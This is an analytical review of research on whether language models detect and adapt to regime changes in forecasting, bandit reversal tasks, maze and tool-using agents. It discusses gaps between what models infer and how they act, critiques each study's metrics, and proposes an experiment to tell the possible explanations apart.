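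Sometimes the models may have expected too much change. When nine countries were involved and Israeli troops had entered Lebanon, all the models gave high probabilities to a further expansion of the war. On the three questions at that stage, Claude scored 0.35 and Gemini 0.42, both worse than answering 50% every time. The most likely reason is that some of the escalation they expected had not happened when the researchers checked, at least a week later. This result is a poor basis for generalising, because all 42 questions concern the same war and their outcomes are closely linked.

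### When news makes forecasts worse

Karkar and Chopra (2026), in *Future Is Unevenly Distributed*, measured the effect of news on a wider range of subjects. They asked GPT-5, GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 150 questions from prediction markets, all about events after the models' knowledge cutoffs. The models answered once without news and once with up to ten extracts from articles that were available when the question opened. These are the averages of the four models' accuracy:

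| Subject | Without news | With news |
|---|---|---|
| Finance | 47% | 59% |
| Sports | 52% | 59% |
| Politics | 67% | 68% |
| Geopolitics | 85% | 80% |
| Technology | 68% | 58% |
| Entertainment | 63% | 49% |
| All subjects | 64% | 62% |

Overall, the news made almost no difference. Each subject had only 25 questions, so the measured differences between subjects are imprecise. The high accuracy on geopolitics may also reflect little skill. If most of those questions were about dramatic events that didn't happen, a model could have reached 85% by answering "no" nearly every time.

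The study also reports Brier scores, but some are impossibly high given the models' accuracy. GPT-4.1 answered 88% of the geopolitical questions correctly but has a Brier score of 0.40. If its probabilities matched its answers, its worst possible score would be 0.88 × 0.25 + 0.12 × 1 = 0.34. The prompt asked for an answer and a "confidence", which the models probably used sometimes for the chance of "yes" and sometimes for the chance that their answer was right. Accuracy is therefore the safer measure.

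Karkar and Chopra describe three errors in detail. In two, ordinary news led a model to expect a break, and in the third it led a model to misread an acronym. When forecasting whether US tariffs on China would exceed 150% by the end of June 2025, one model correctly answered no, then switched to yes after reading headlines that such a rise was likely. Another correctly predicted that the S&P 500 was unlikely to be above 6,050 on June 13, but reversed its forecast after reading about record highs. Karkar and Chopra don't count how often such errors happened. The tariff and S&P 500 cases resemble the overreaction to noisy signals that Massey and Wu found in people.

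### "No", good news and no change

People often say that language models favour the status quo, but this could refer to any of three biases. A model might tend to answer "no", to expect good outcomes, or to expect things to stay as they are. These are easy to confuse, because for most forecasting questions "no" also means no change. Four questions separate them:

| Question | Bias towards "no" | Bias towards good outcomes | Bias towards no change |
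|---|---|---|---|
| Will the ceasefire collapse by June 30? | Too low | Too low | Too low |
| Will the ceasefire still hold on June 30? | Too low | Too high | Too high |
| Will the war end by June 30? | Too low | Too high | Too low |
| Will the war still be going on June 30? | Too low | Too low | Too high |

Pratt and colleagues reported something like the first bias in *Can Language Models Use Forecasting Strategies?* (2024). Models tended to guess that most events were unlikely to happen. In many forecasting datasets most events don't happen, so this habit can produce a decent score without any forecasting skill. The finding doesn't show how the models would answer a question where "yes" means no change.

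OptimismBench set out to measure the second bias. Cho and Koshiyama described 60 situations, such as a student taking an exam, and asked 16 models for the probability of success and, separately, for the probability of failure. Their score for each situation is

skew = P(success) − (100 − P(failure)).

A model that gives 60% for passing and 50% for not passing has a skew of +10, labeled optimistic. Fourteen models had positive average skews, from +4.2 to +16.6. Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged −5.1 and −7.7.

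However, the formula is the sum of the two probabilities minus 100. A model that gives 50% for passing and 60% for failing also gets +10, although it rates failure as more likely. One that gives every student a 95% chance of passing and a 5% chance of failing gets zero, however unrealistic that is. The skew shows whether a model gives too much probability to whatever event the question names, which is closer to a bias towards "yes" than to optimism. The headline figures don't distinguish between the two, but looking at the success and failure answers separately could.

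The bias disappeared when the description included a base rate. When told that a programme accepts 25% of applicants, every model gave the matching probabilities. This shows that models can copy a rate correctly, but copying the old rate after a regime change is a mistake. A better test would give the old acceptance rate, add that the programme has since doubled its places, and check how far the model moves from 25%.

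None of these studies measures a bias towards no change. A low probability of change is often correct, so measuring such a bias would require many sets of questions like the four above, with known outcomes. The evidence from the war and the tariff question suggests that models sometimes overestimate the probability of change.

### When a small revision is correct

Whether a model has revised its forecast too little depends partly on how rare the event is, as in the earlier example of the jumping rate. Suppose a report of a split in the cabinet is five times as likely when the government is about to fall as when it isn't. If the chance of a fall was 2%, the report should raise the odds from 0.02 to 0.10 and the probability to 9%, an increase of 7 percentage points. If the chance was 20%, the same report should raise it to 56%, an increase of 36 points.

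EvolveCast compares the size of a model's forecast revisions with the crowd's in two ways. The first uses percentage points. If the model starts at 2% and the crowd starts at 20%, the model will seem to underreact on this measure, even if it weighs the news perfectly and only its starting point is wrong. The second measure divides each revision by the average of the forecasts before and after it, which will make the same model seem to overreact. Comparing the factors by which the model and the crowd multiply their odds would separate a wrong starting point from a wrong revision.

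An event's rarity can justify a small revision to a forecast, but not a revision in the wrong direction, which the models in OptimismBench often made. Rarity also doesn't justify a small revision once a change is certain. If reliable sources report that the government has resigned, the forecast should go almost to 100%, however seldom governments resign.

Small revisions should also add up. Three independent reports, each five times as likely before a fall as otherwise, multiply the odds by 125 and raise a 2% chance to 72%. A model that treats each report as minor and returns to the base rate every time would look sensible at each step but miss the change. Researchers could test for this by giving a model such reports one after another. The closest test so far is the EvolveCast test with all the headlines, where more news made the larger models agree less with the crowd. However, those headlines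 were not independent and did not all point the same way.

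## The difference between what a model can infer and how it behaves

When a forecast stays near the old base rate after several warning signs, the model may have missed the change, or it may have inferred the change and kept its forecast anyway. The forecast alone can't show which. Researchers can also examine the model's activations, ask it whether anything has changed, and give it a decision to make, but the results don't always agree.

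### Four readings of one model

Suppose a prompt lists the results of a machine that has succeeded on about 20% of its tries, and the last three tries were all successes. As in the earlier example, the success rate may have jumped to 80%, and the hazard rate is 0.02. An ideal forecaster would put the probability of a jump at 64%. A researcher can take four readings of a language model on this sequence:

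1. The decoded reading comes from a probe, which the researcher trains on activations from other sequences to estimate the probability of a change. The ideal value is 64%.
2. The stated reading is the model's answer when the researcher asks how likely it is that the success rate has changed. The ideal answer is also 64%.
3. The forecast is the probability the model gives for a success on the next try. Allowing for a jump just before that try, the ideal is 0.65 × 0.8 + 0.35 × 0.2 = 59%.
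4. The choice is what the model does when something depends on the outcome, for example when it can have 70 cents for certain or a dollar if the next try succeeds. A player who wants the most money on average should take the 70 cents.

The same player would have taken the 70 cents before the three successes, so the right choice has stayed the same even though the probability of a jump has risen from almost zero to 64%. If the sure payment were 40 cents, the three successes should change the choice. A single choice therefore shows only whether the forecast is above or below a threshold.

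| Readings | Why they can differ |
|---|---|
| Decoded and stated | The model may not use the decoded information to answer, or the question may set off a calculation that the model had not made before |
| Decoded and forecast | Later layers may ignore information that a probe finds in earlier ones |
| Decoded and choice | The model may copy its earlier choices from the prompt |
| Stated and forecast | The model may recognise a change but have a poor estimate of the new rate |
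| Stated and choice | The stakes may justify the old choice, or the model may fail to work out what its answer implies |
| Forecast and choice | A forecast can move a long way without crossing the threshold for a different choice |

A probe can decode information that does not affect the model's behaviour, because the probe is a separate program. The network has read the last few results, so they are probably somewhere in its activations. A powerful probe could count the successes and calculate a probability of change that the network never computed. Simple probes reduce this risk, but they can still find information that the rest of the network ignores, as the experiments on OLMo-2-1B showed. The experiment in *The Shape of Beliefs* that altered the activations is therefore stronger evidence that the model uses the information than the accuracy of the paper's probes is.

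### Reversal tasks

Psychologists study adaptation with a bandit task in which the better option becomes the worse one without warning, a change called a reversal. Suppose the left option gives a reward on 80% of trials and the right option on 20%, and these rates may swap. A left choice is four times as likely to go unrewarded after the swap as before it, so the calculation is the same as for the jumping rate. A player who knows the two rates should switch after three unrewarded left choices in a row if the hazard rate is 0.02, and after five if it is 0.001.

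A simpler rule is to repeat a choice that was rewarded and switch after one that wasn't. If one option is always rewarded and the other never is, this "win-stay, lose-switch" rule is optimal, because the first unrewarded choice means a reversal has happened. *Prefrontal scaling of reward prediction error readout gates reinforcement-derived adaptive behavior* (2025) reports that people in such a task typically made only one error at each reversal, while macaques took several trials to adjust.

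With rates of 80% and 20%, the rule also responds to chance losses. It picks the better option on only 80% of trials and wins on 68%, while a player who always picks the better option wins on 80%. But it returns to its usual level one trial after a reversal, because whatever the player chose last, the rule has an 80% chance of leading to the better option on the next trial. Fast recovery in a reversal task is therefore weak evidence that a model represents change.

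*Reflection-Bench* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gave 16 language models a task of this kind, with a reversal after trial 20. Many models adapted, mostly with a win-stay, lose-switch strategy, but the lowest-scoring ones kept choosing the old option. In a second task, one option always gave a reward and the other never did, and the two swapped every two trials. None of the models found this pattern in 40 trials.

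The hazard rate in that second task is zero after the first trial of a block and one after the second, so a player who has found the pattern can win every time. Win-stay, lose-switch loses the first trial of every block after the opening one and wins 21 of 40 trials, about as many as random guessing. The small networks of Genewein and colleagues learned to predict regular switches by training on such sequences, whereas the language models had to work out the pattern from a single game. The language models included o1-preview, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, all now old, and there seem to be no published scores for newer models on this task.

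The same benchmark included a card-sorting test, in which the player must work out from feedback whether to match cards by shape, colour or number, and the rule changes without warning. Average accuracy was 80% under the first rule, shape, then 44% for colour, 26% for number, and 76% when the rule returned to shape. Li and colleagues take this as a failure to adapt to changing rules. Because shape always came first, however, the results may instead reflect a bias towards matching by shape. *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior* (2025) also found that models made more card-sorting errors by sticking to an old rule than in other ways, although they beat people at gambling tasks.

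### Predicting choices and making them

Centaur is a version of Llama 3.1 70B that researchers fine-tuned on people's choices in 160 psychology experiments. *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues, 2025) tested it on 100 trials with reward rates of 80% and 20% and a single reversal after trial 50. In one test, Centaur received another player's choices and rewards up to each trial and predicted that player's next choice. In the other, it made its own choices, and the prompt contained only the results of those choices.

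Centaur predicted choices better than the original Llama, but it adapted less clearly to the reversal when it played by itself. In some runs, it chose the first option on every trial after the opening few, both before and after the reversal. In others, it kept switching between the options, seemingly at random. The original Llama's choices looked more like those of a player who adapts. Namazova and colleagues do not report what share of Centaur's runs failed.

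A model can predict a player's choices well and still adapt poorly when it plays. If a player repeats the previous choice on 95% of trials, a program that always predicts a repeat will be right 95% of the time, but it will never switch when it plays by itself. The first test hides this fault because the player's switch appears in the prompt one trial later, and the program then predicts repeats of the new choice. Forecasting tests can hide the same fault, because a model that continues a series well when it receives each new value may do badly when it has to continue from its own forecasts.

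*S1CogBench* (2026) gives a clearer example of a model whose forecast-like probabilities changed while its choices did not. Minitaur, the small version of Centaur, chose the same option on all 800 trials of a task with repeated reversals. The probability it gave for that option varied between 56% and 93%, so the feedback did affect it, but never enough to change its choice. A researcher who recorded only the choices would conclude that the feedback had no effect.

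Three other models in *S1CogBench* did adapt. They picked the better option on 37% to 55% of the first five trials after a reversal, and on 83% to 91% of trials 15 to 19. Four more models, including versions of Llama and Qwen, picked it on only 43% to 55% of those later trials, about as often as they would have by guessing.

### Learning rates from options that never changed

A learning rate seems to offer a direct measure of how fast a model adapts. Wang, Ward and Zhang (2026), in *Rigidity in LLM Bandits with Implications for Human-AI Dyads*, had DeepSeek, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 play a game with two options for 100 trials, 200 times in each condition. They then fitted a standard learning model to the choices:

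new estimate = old estimate + A × (reward − old estimate).

After each result, only the estimate for the chosen option changes. It moves toward the reward by a fraction A of the gap between them, where A is the learning rate. A second parameter measures how consistently the player picks the option with the higher estimate.

The fitted learning rates were between 0.09 and 0.22 when both options gave a reward on 25% of trials, and between 0.17 and 0.33 when one gave a reward on 75% and the other on 25%. The reward rates never changed during a game, so the study did not test adaptation to a regime change. Wang and colleagues leave changing rewards to future work.

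A low learning rate is appropriate when rewards are stable, and a language model might raise its rate if it had reason to expect change, as people did in the cannon game of Nassar and colleagues. The fitted rates also aren't especially low. A rate of 0.22 closes half the gap to a new average in three trials, and a rate of 0.09 does so in eight.

The other parameter is harder to interpret. Its estimate reached the researchers' upper limit of 5 in nearly every condition, so its true value could be higher. The limit may also have distorted the learning rates, because the two parameters were estimated together from the same choices.

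If the fitted model is right, neglecting the other option would cause the player more trouble in a reversal than slow learning would. Suppose the better option pays on 75% of trials and the other on 25%, and then the rates swap. The player's estimate for the familiar option would soon fall towards 25%. But the player has hardly tried the other option, so its estimate for that one would probably stay at 25% or less, leaving it little reason to switch.

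### Knowing what to do and doing it

Some experiments compare what a model works out with what it does. *LLMs are Greedy Agents* (Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues, 2025) tested Gemma 2 27B, an open-weight model from Google, on a bandit game that it had to play using the standard "upper confidence bound" algorithm. This algorithm scores each option by its average reward so far plus a bonus for being rarely tried, then picks the option with the highest score. At every step, the model had to write out the scores and then choose an option.

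The model's calculations pointed to the right option 87% of the time. In those cases, it chose that option only 21% of the time, and 58% of the time it chose the best-scoring option it had already tried (the paper's introduction gives 64%). These two options differ only when an untried option has the highest score, so in the 58% the model calculated that an untried option was best but chose a familiar one. The rewards in these games didn't change, so the gap concerns exploration rather than adaptation to regime changes.

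The researchers also gave the models histories in which one option appeared many times in a row. The smallest Gemma model chose that option 96% of the time regardless of its reward, compared with 14% for the largest. After a reversal, a small model could therefore keep choosing the old option just because a long stable period has filled the prompt with it. When the researchers made the largest model try every option at the start, it performed almost as well as the algorithm, so it could use evidence about rewards once it had some. Reinforcement learning that rewarded good play also made smaller models explore more.

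### A source that reports the opposite

A change in reports can mean that the world has changed or that the source has stopped telling the truth. Nik Khah (2026), in *Easy to Catch a Liar, Hard to Clear an Honest One*, designed a game in which both causes produce exactly the same reports:

1. There are two options, and exactly one pays a point. For four rounds, a source reports every result accurately.
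2. In the next two rounds, the reports may flip. Either the options have swapped values, which is a regime change, or the source has begun to report the opposite of every result. Both may also happen together, and then the reports stay the same.
3. A verified record gives the true result of one of these two rounds, which shows whether the source is still accurate.
4. Two new options appear. The source reports that one pays and the other doesn't.
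5. In separate prompts, the model answers whether the source is accurate and which of the new options pays. It must reply with a single letter, without written reasoning.

Two Qwen models and Llama 3.1 70B recognised a lying source in 93% to 100% of cases. They should then have chosen the new option that the source reported as losing. But when they had identified the lie, the Qwen models still followed the source's report 80% to 88% of the time, and Llama did so 56% to 63% of the time.

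These figures probably overstate the gap between belief and action. When the prompt stated what the source had done, the models picked the right new option about 99% of the time, so they could act on a written diagnosis. In the main test, the prompt for the second question did not include the model's diagnosis, so the model had to compare the record with the report, conclude that the source was lying, and reverse a different report in one step. A model that first wrote down its conclusion might have chosen correctly, but Nik Khah did not test this.

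The results for honest sources are more relevant to regime change. When the options had swapped and the source reported this accurately, the models still called the source a liar in 24% to 58% of cases, even though the record showed it was honest. Misreading explains part of this, since Llama got only 74% of these cases right when the prompt stated the answer. Without the record, the models blamed the source for flipped reports in 69% to 100% of cases. A forecasting model with the same tendency could detect a break in a series, attribute it to faulty data, and keep its old forecast.

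Nik Khah also told the models that swaps and lies were about equally common. This changed their accuracy on honest sources after a swap by −9 to +3 percentage points. He suggests cautiously that the models may not have considered a swap at all. But an ideal reasoner would also ignore how common swaps and lies are, because the verified record already determines the answer. A prompt without the record would test his suggestion properly, because the answer would then depend entirely on how common each cause is.

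### Changes of mind in a maze

*The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents* (Okcu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight OpenAI model, as it moved through a small maze to collect a key, open a door and reach a goal. The model saw the whole map at every step. The researchers interrupted its reasoning at many points, made it name a move, and separately asked it six factual questions about its current situation.

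The preferred move changed 682 times in the cases examined. At least one of the six answers changed from wrong to right or from right to wrong in only 14 of these (2.1%). This is weaker evidence than it seems that actions and beliefs are disconnected, because the map did not change while the model was thinking, so there was little reason for its beliefs about the map to change. Most of the changes of move may simply be the result of reconsidering the route. The measure also misses changes in confidence, such as when a model goes from 60% to 90% sure of a correct answer.

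Other results in the study are better evidence of a gap. The model switched from a best move to a worse one 161 times, and in 66 of these cases all six answers remained correct. In three cases that the researchers examined, it correctly answered that a wall blocked a direction and then tried to go that way.

The study also compared edits to activations with edits to text. A probe could predict fairly well from activations late in the reasoning how settled the model was on a move. But pushing those activations in a direction associated with a particular move produced that move in only 3.6% of cases, the same rate as pushing them in a random direction. Adding a sentence stating that the model's second choice was correct usually changed its preferred move. This happened in every case where the model had been less than 70% sure, and in 62.5% of cases where it had been at least 95% sure.

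The activation edits had only a weak effect, which is consistent with the idea that information can be decoded from a model without controlling its behaviour. However, the probe measured how settled the model was, while the edits were meant to change which move it preferred. Okcu and colleagues rightly say that the result doesn't prove the information was unused.

They report that reasoning brought the model's actions closer to its beliefs. The value lost by not choosing the best move, given the decoded beliefs and the model's inferred preferences, fell from 0.47 before reasoning to 0.27 after. But the preferences inferred before reasoning predicted only 29% of moves in new situations, compared with 25% for guessing among four moves. The 0.47 loss may therefore be due more to a poor estimate of the model's preferences than to its behaviour.

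### Newer models

The gap may be smaller in more capable models. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) compared models' stated probabilities with their choices when the prompt gave a rule for deciding. GPT-5.6 Terra came close to applying the rule to its stated probability. The choices of less capable models fit their stated probabilities less well but still varied systematically, as if guided by a degree of belief that the stated number didn't fully capture. A mismatch between a weak model's stated probability and its choice may therefore come from a poor measurement of its belief.

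The most relevant test for current models concerns software agents that call tools. In *Set-shifting Behavioral Test for Harnessed Agents*, Ye (2026) gave agents three groups of tools that did the same job, but only one group worked reliably at any time. The reliable group changed without notice during a 90-turn session, and the agents could detect the change only from failures. After a change to a group that had never been reliable before, GPT-5.5 completed 87% of tasks, DeepSeek V4 Pro 66%, MiMo-V2.5 60% and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite 39%.

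Ye then added an instruction to reuse the tool that had last worked and to switch groups after a failure. The table shows the effect on his accuracy score and on how often the agent left out the reliable group after such a change.

| Model | Score without instruction | Score with instruction | Reliable group left out, without instruction | Reliable group left out, with instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
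| GPT-5.5 | 0.14 | 0.86 | 18% | 0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.38 | 0.74 | 36% | 0% |
| MiMo-V2.5 | 0.13 | 0.15 | 34% | 44% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 0.25 | 0.32 | 61% | 52% |

The rise in GPT-5.5's score exaggerates the improvement. The score multiplies together the shares of calls that went to the reliable group in each period. An agent that always called the reliable group and one other would score 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 over two periods without failing a single task. GPT-5.5 often hedged in a similar way by calling several groups at once, and the instruction mostly stopped it from making the extra calls.

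The last two columns are a fairer measure, and they suggest that GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek could recognise the failures and needed only a rule for responding to them. The other two models barely improved with the same rule and feedback. However, the rule applied after any failure, so the models could follow it without inferring that the reliable group had changed.

### What carries over to forecasting

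A bandit player sees only the rewards of the options it picks, so it cannot detect that an option it never picks has become better if its usual option stays the same. A model that forecasts a series in its prompt sees every value regardless of its earlier predictions, so the failure to explore in Schmied and colleagues' study does not arise there. A similar failure can occur when a model chooses what to search for, because a model that looks only for news about its old explanation may never find the evidence against it.

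Reversals are also easier to adapt to than most regime changes. After a reversal, the player only has to switch to the other option, while a forecaster after a structural break must estimate a level or trend that may never have occurred before. Success in a two-option reversal task is therefore weak evidence that a model can make such an estimate.

The maze experiment and the game with the lying source both show that a model can answer a question correctly without using that information in its next action, though neither measures adaptation to a changing series. They also suggest that a conclusion has more influence once it is written in the prompt. A researcher could test this in forecasting by asking a model to write down whether the regime has changed before it gives a forecast.

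### Why a forecast may not move

Suppose a model reads the three successes in a row and forecasts a 25% chance of another. If the hazard rate is 0.02, the ideal forecast is 59%. The model's forecast could be too low for several reasons, which call for different remedies.

The model may have inferred nothing from the run of successes, or it may have inferred that the rate had probably changed but not adjusted its forecast.

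A third possibility is that the model assumes a low hazard rate. At a rate of 0.001, the ideal forecast after three successes is 25%, which is exactly the model's answer.

The prompt may also imply that nothing will change. If a user writes that a technician set the machine to 20% that morning, or asks the model to continue the pattern, stability is a reasonable assumption. This too lowers the assumed hazard rate, but because of the user's wording rather than the model's training.

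Finally, the model may detect an anomaly but attribute it to errors in the records, as the models in Nik Khah's game often did. Any of these causes could explain the cautious revisions that Yuan and colleagues reported in forecasts of world events.

### An experiment to separate the explanations

*CogBench* (2024) is a partial precedent because it collected both choices and stated confidence under a known hazard rate. It told models that the better of two options would change every 18 to 22 trials, and asked after each choice how confident they were in it. But the hazard rate was the same in every game, and confidence in a choice is different from belief that a change has happened.

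A fuller experiment could use the machine with two settings, 20% and 80%, and take all four readings:

1. Generate several hundred lists of results. Some end with three successes in a row, some with five, and some with no unusual run.
2. Put each list into prompts that are identical except for what they imply about change. One gives no hazard rate, one states that the setting changes on about 1 try in 50, and one states 1 in 1,000. Another includes the remark about the technician, and a last one guarantees that the records are accurate.
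3. Make four copies of each prompt and take one reading from each, so that no answer can influence another. For the choice, vary the sure payment from 10 to 90 cents to find the point at which the model stops betting on a success.
4. In a fifth copy, ask whether the setting has changed, leave the answer in the prompt, and then ask for the forecast.
5. Repeat everything with and without written reasoning.

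The ideal readings are for a forecaster who was sure of the 20% setting before the run began. A player who maximises average winnings should stop betting when the sure payment in cents exceeds the forecast in per cent.

| Run of successes | Stated hazard rate | Probability of a change | Forecast of a success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 in 50 | 64% | 59% |
| 3 | 1 in 1,000 | 8% | 25% |
| 5 | 1 in 50 | 97% | 78% |
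| 5 | 1 in 1,000 | 58% | 55% |

Each explanation predicts a different pattern:

| Explanation | Decoded and stated readings | Forecast and choice | What should move the forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| No inference | Hardly move, whatever the hazard rate | Hardly move | Telling the model that the setting has changed |
| Inference not used | Close to the ideal | Stay near the old rate | Asking about change first |
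| Low assumed hazard rate | Move after five successes but hardly after three | The same | Stating a rate of 1 in 50 |
| Prompt implies stability | Low only with the remark about the technician | The same | Removing the remark |
| Blames the records | Notice an odd run but give a low probability of change | Hardly move | Guaranteeing that the records are accurate |

Asking whether the setting has changed may itself suggest that it has. The lists without an unusual run control for this. If the question raises the forecast as much for these lists as for the others, the model is reacting to the hint rather than the evidence.

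The decoded reading also needs a control, in which the model sees the same list of results with two different hazard rates. A probe that has only learned to count recent successes will give the same reading for both, while a probe that decodes the model's probability of a change should give about 64% for the 1-in-50 rate and 8% for the 1-in-1,000 rate. A powerful probe might still calculate that probability itself from the results and the stated hazard rate. To check whether the model uses the information, the researcher can replace the activations from the 1-in-1,000 prompt with those from the 1-in-50 prompt. If the forecast then rises from about 25% towards 59%, the model uses something in those activations.

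A model may also adapt its forecast while answering that nothing has changed. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (2026) offers a test for this, which assumes that a full report of a belief should contain everything relevant that the model has inferred. The researcher trains one simple program to predict whether a change happened using only the model's stated probability, and a second using both that probability and the model's choice. If the second program is more accurate on new lists, the choice contains information that the stated probability left out. For this test, the lists must come from a process with the hazard rate stated in the prompt, because otherwise even an honest and well-reasoned probability would be wrong about how often changes occur.
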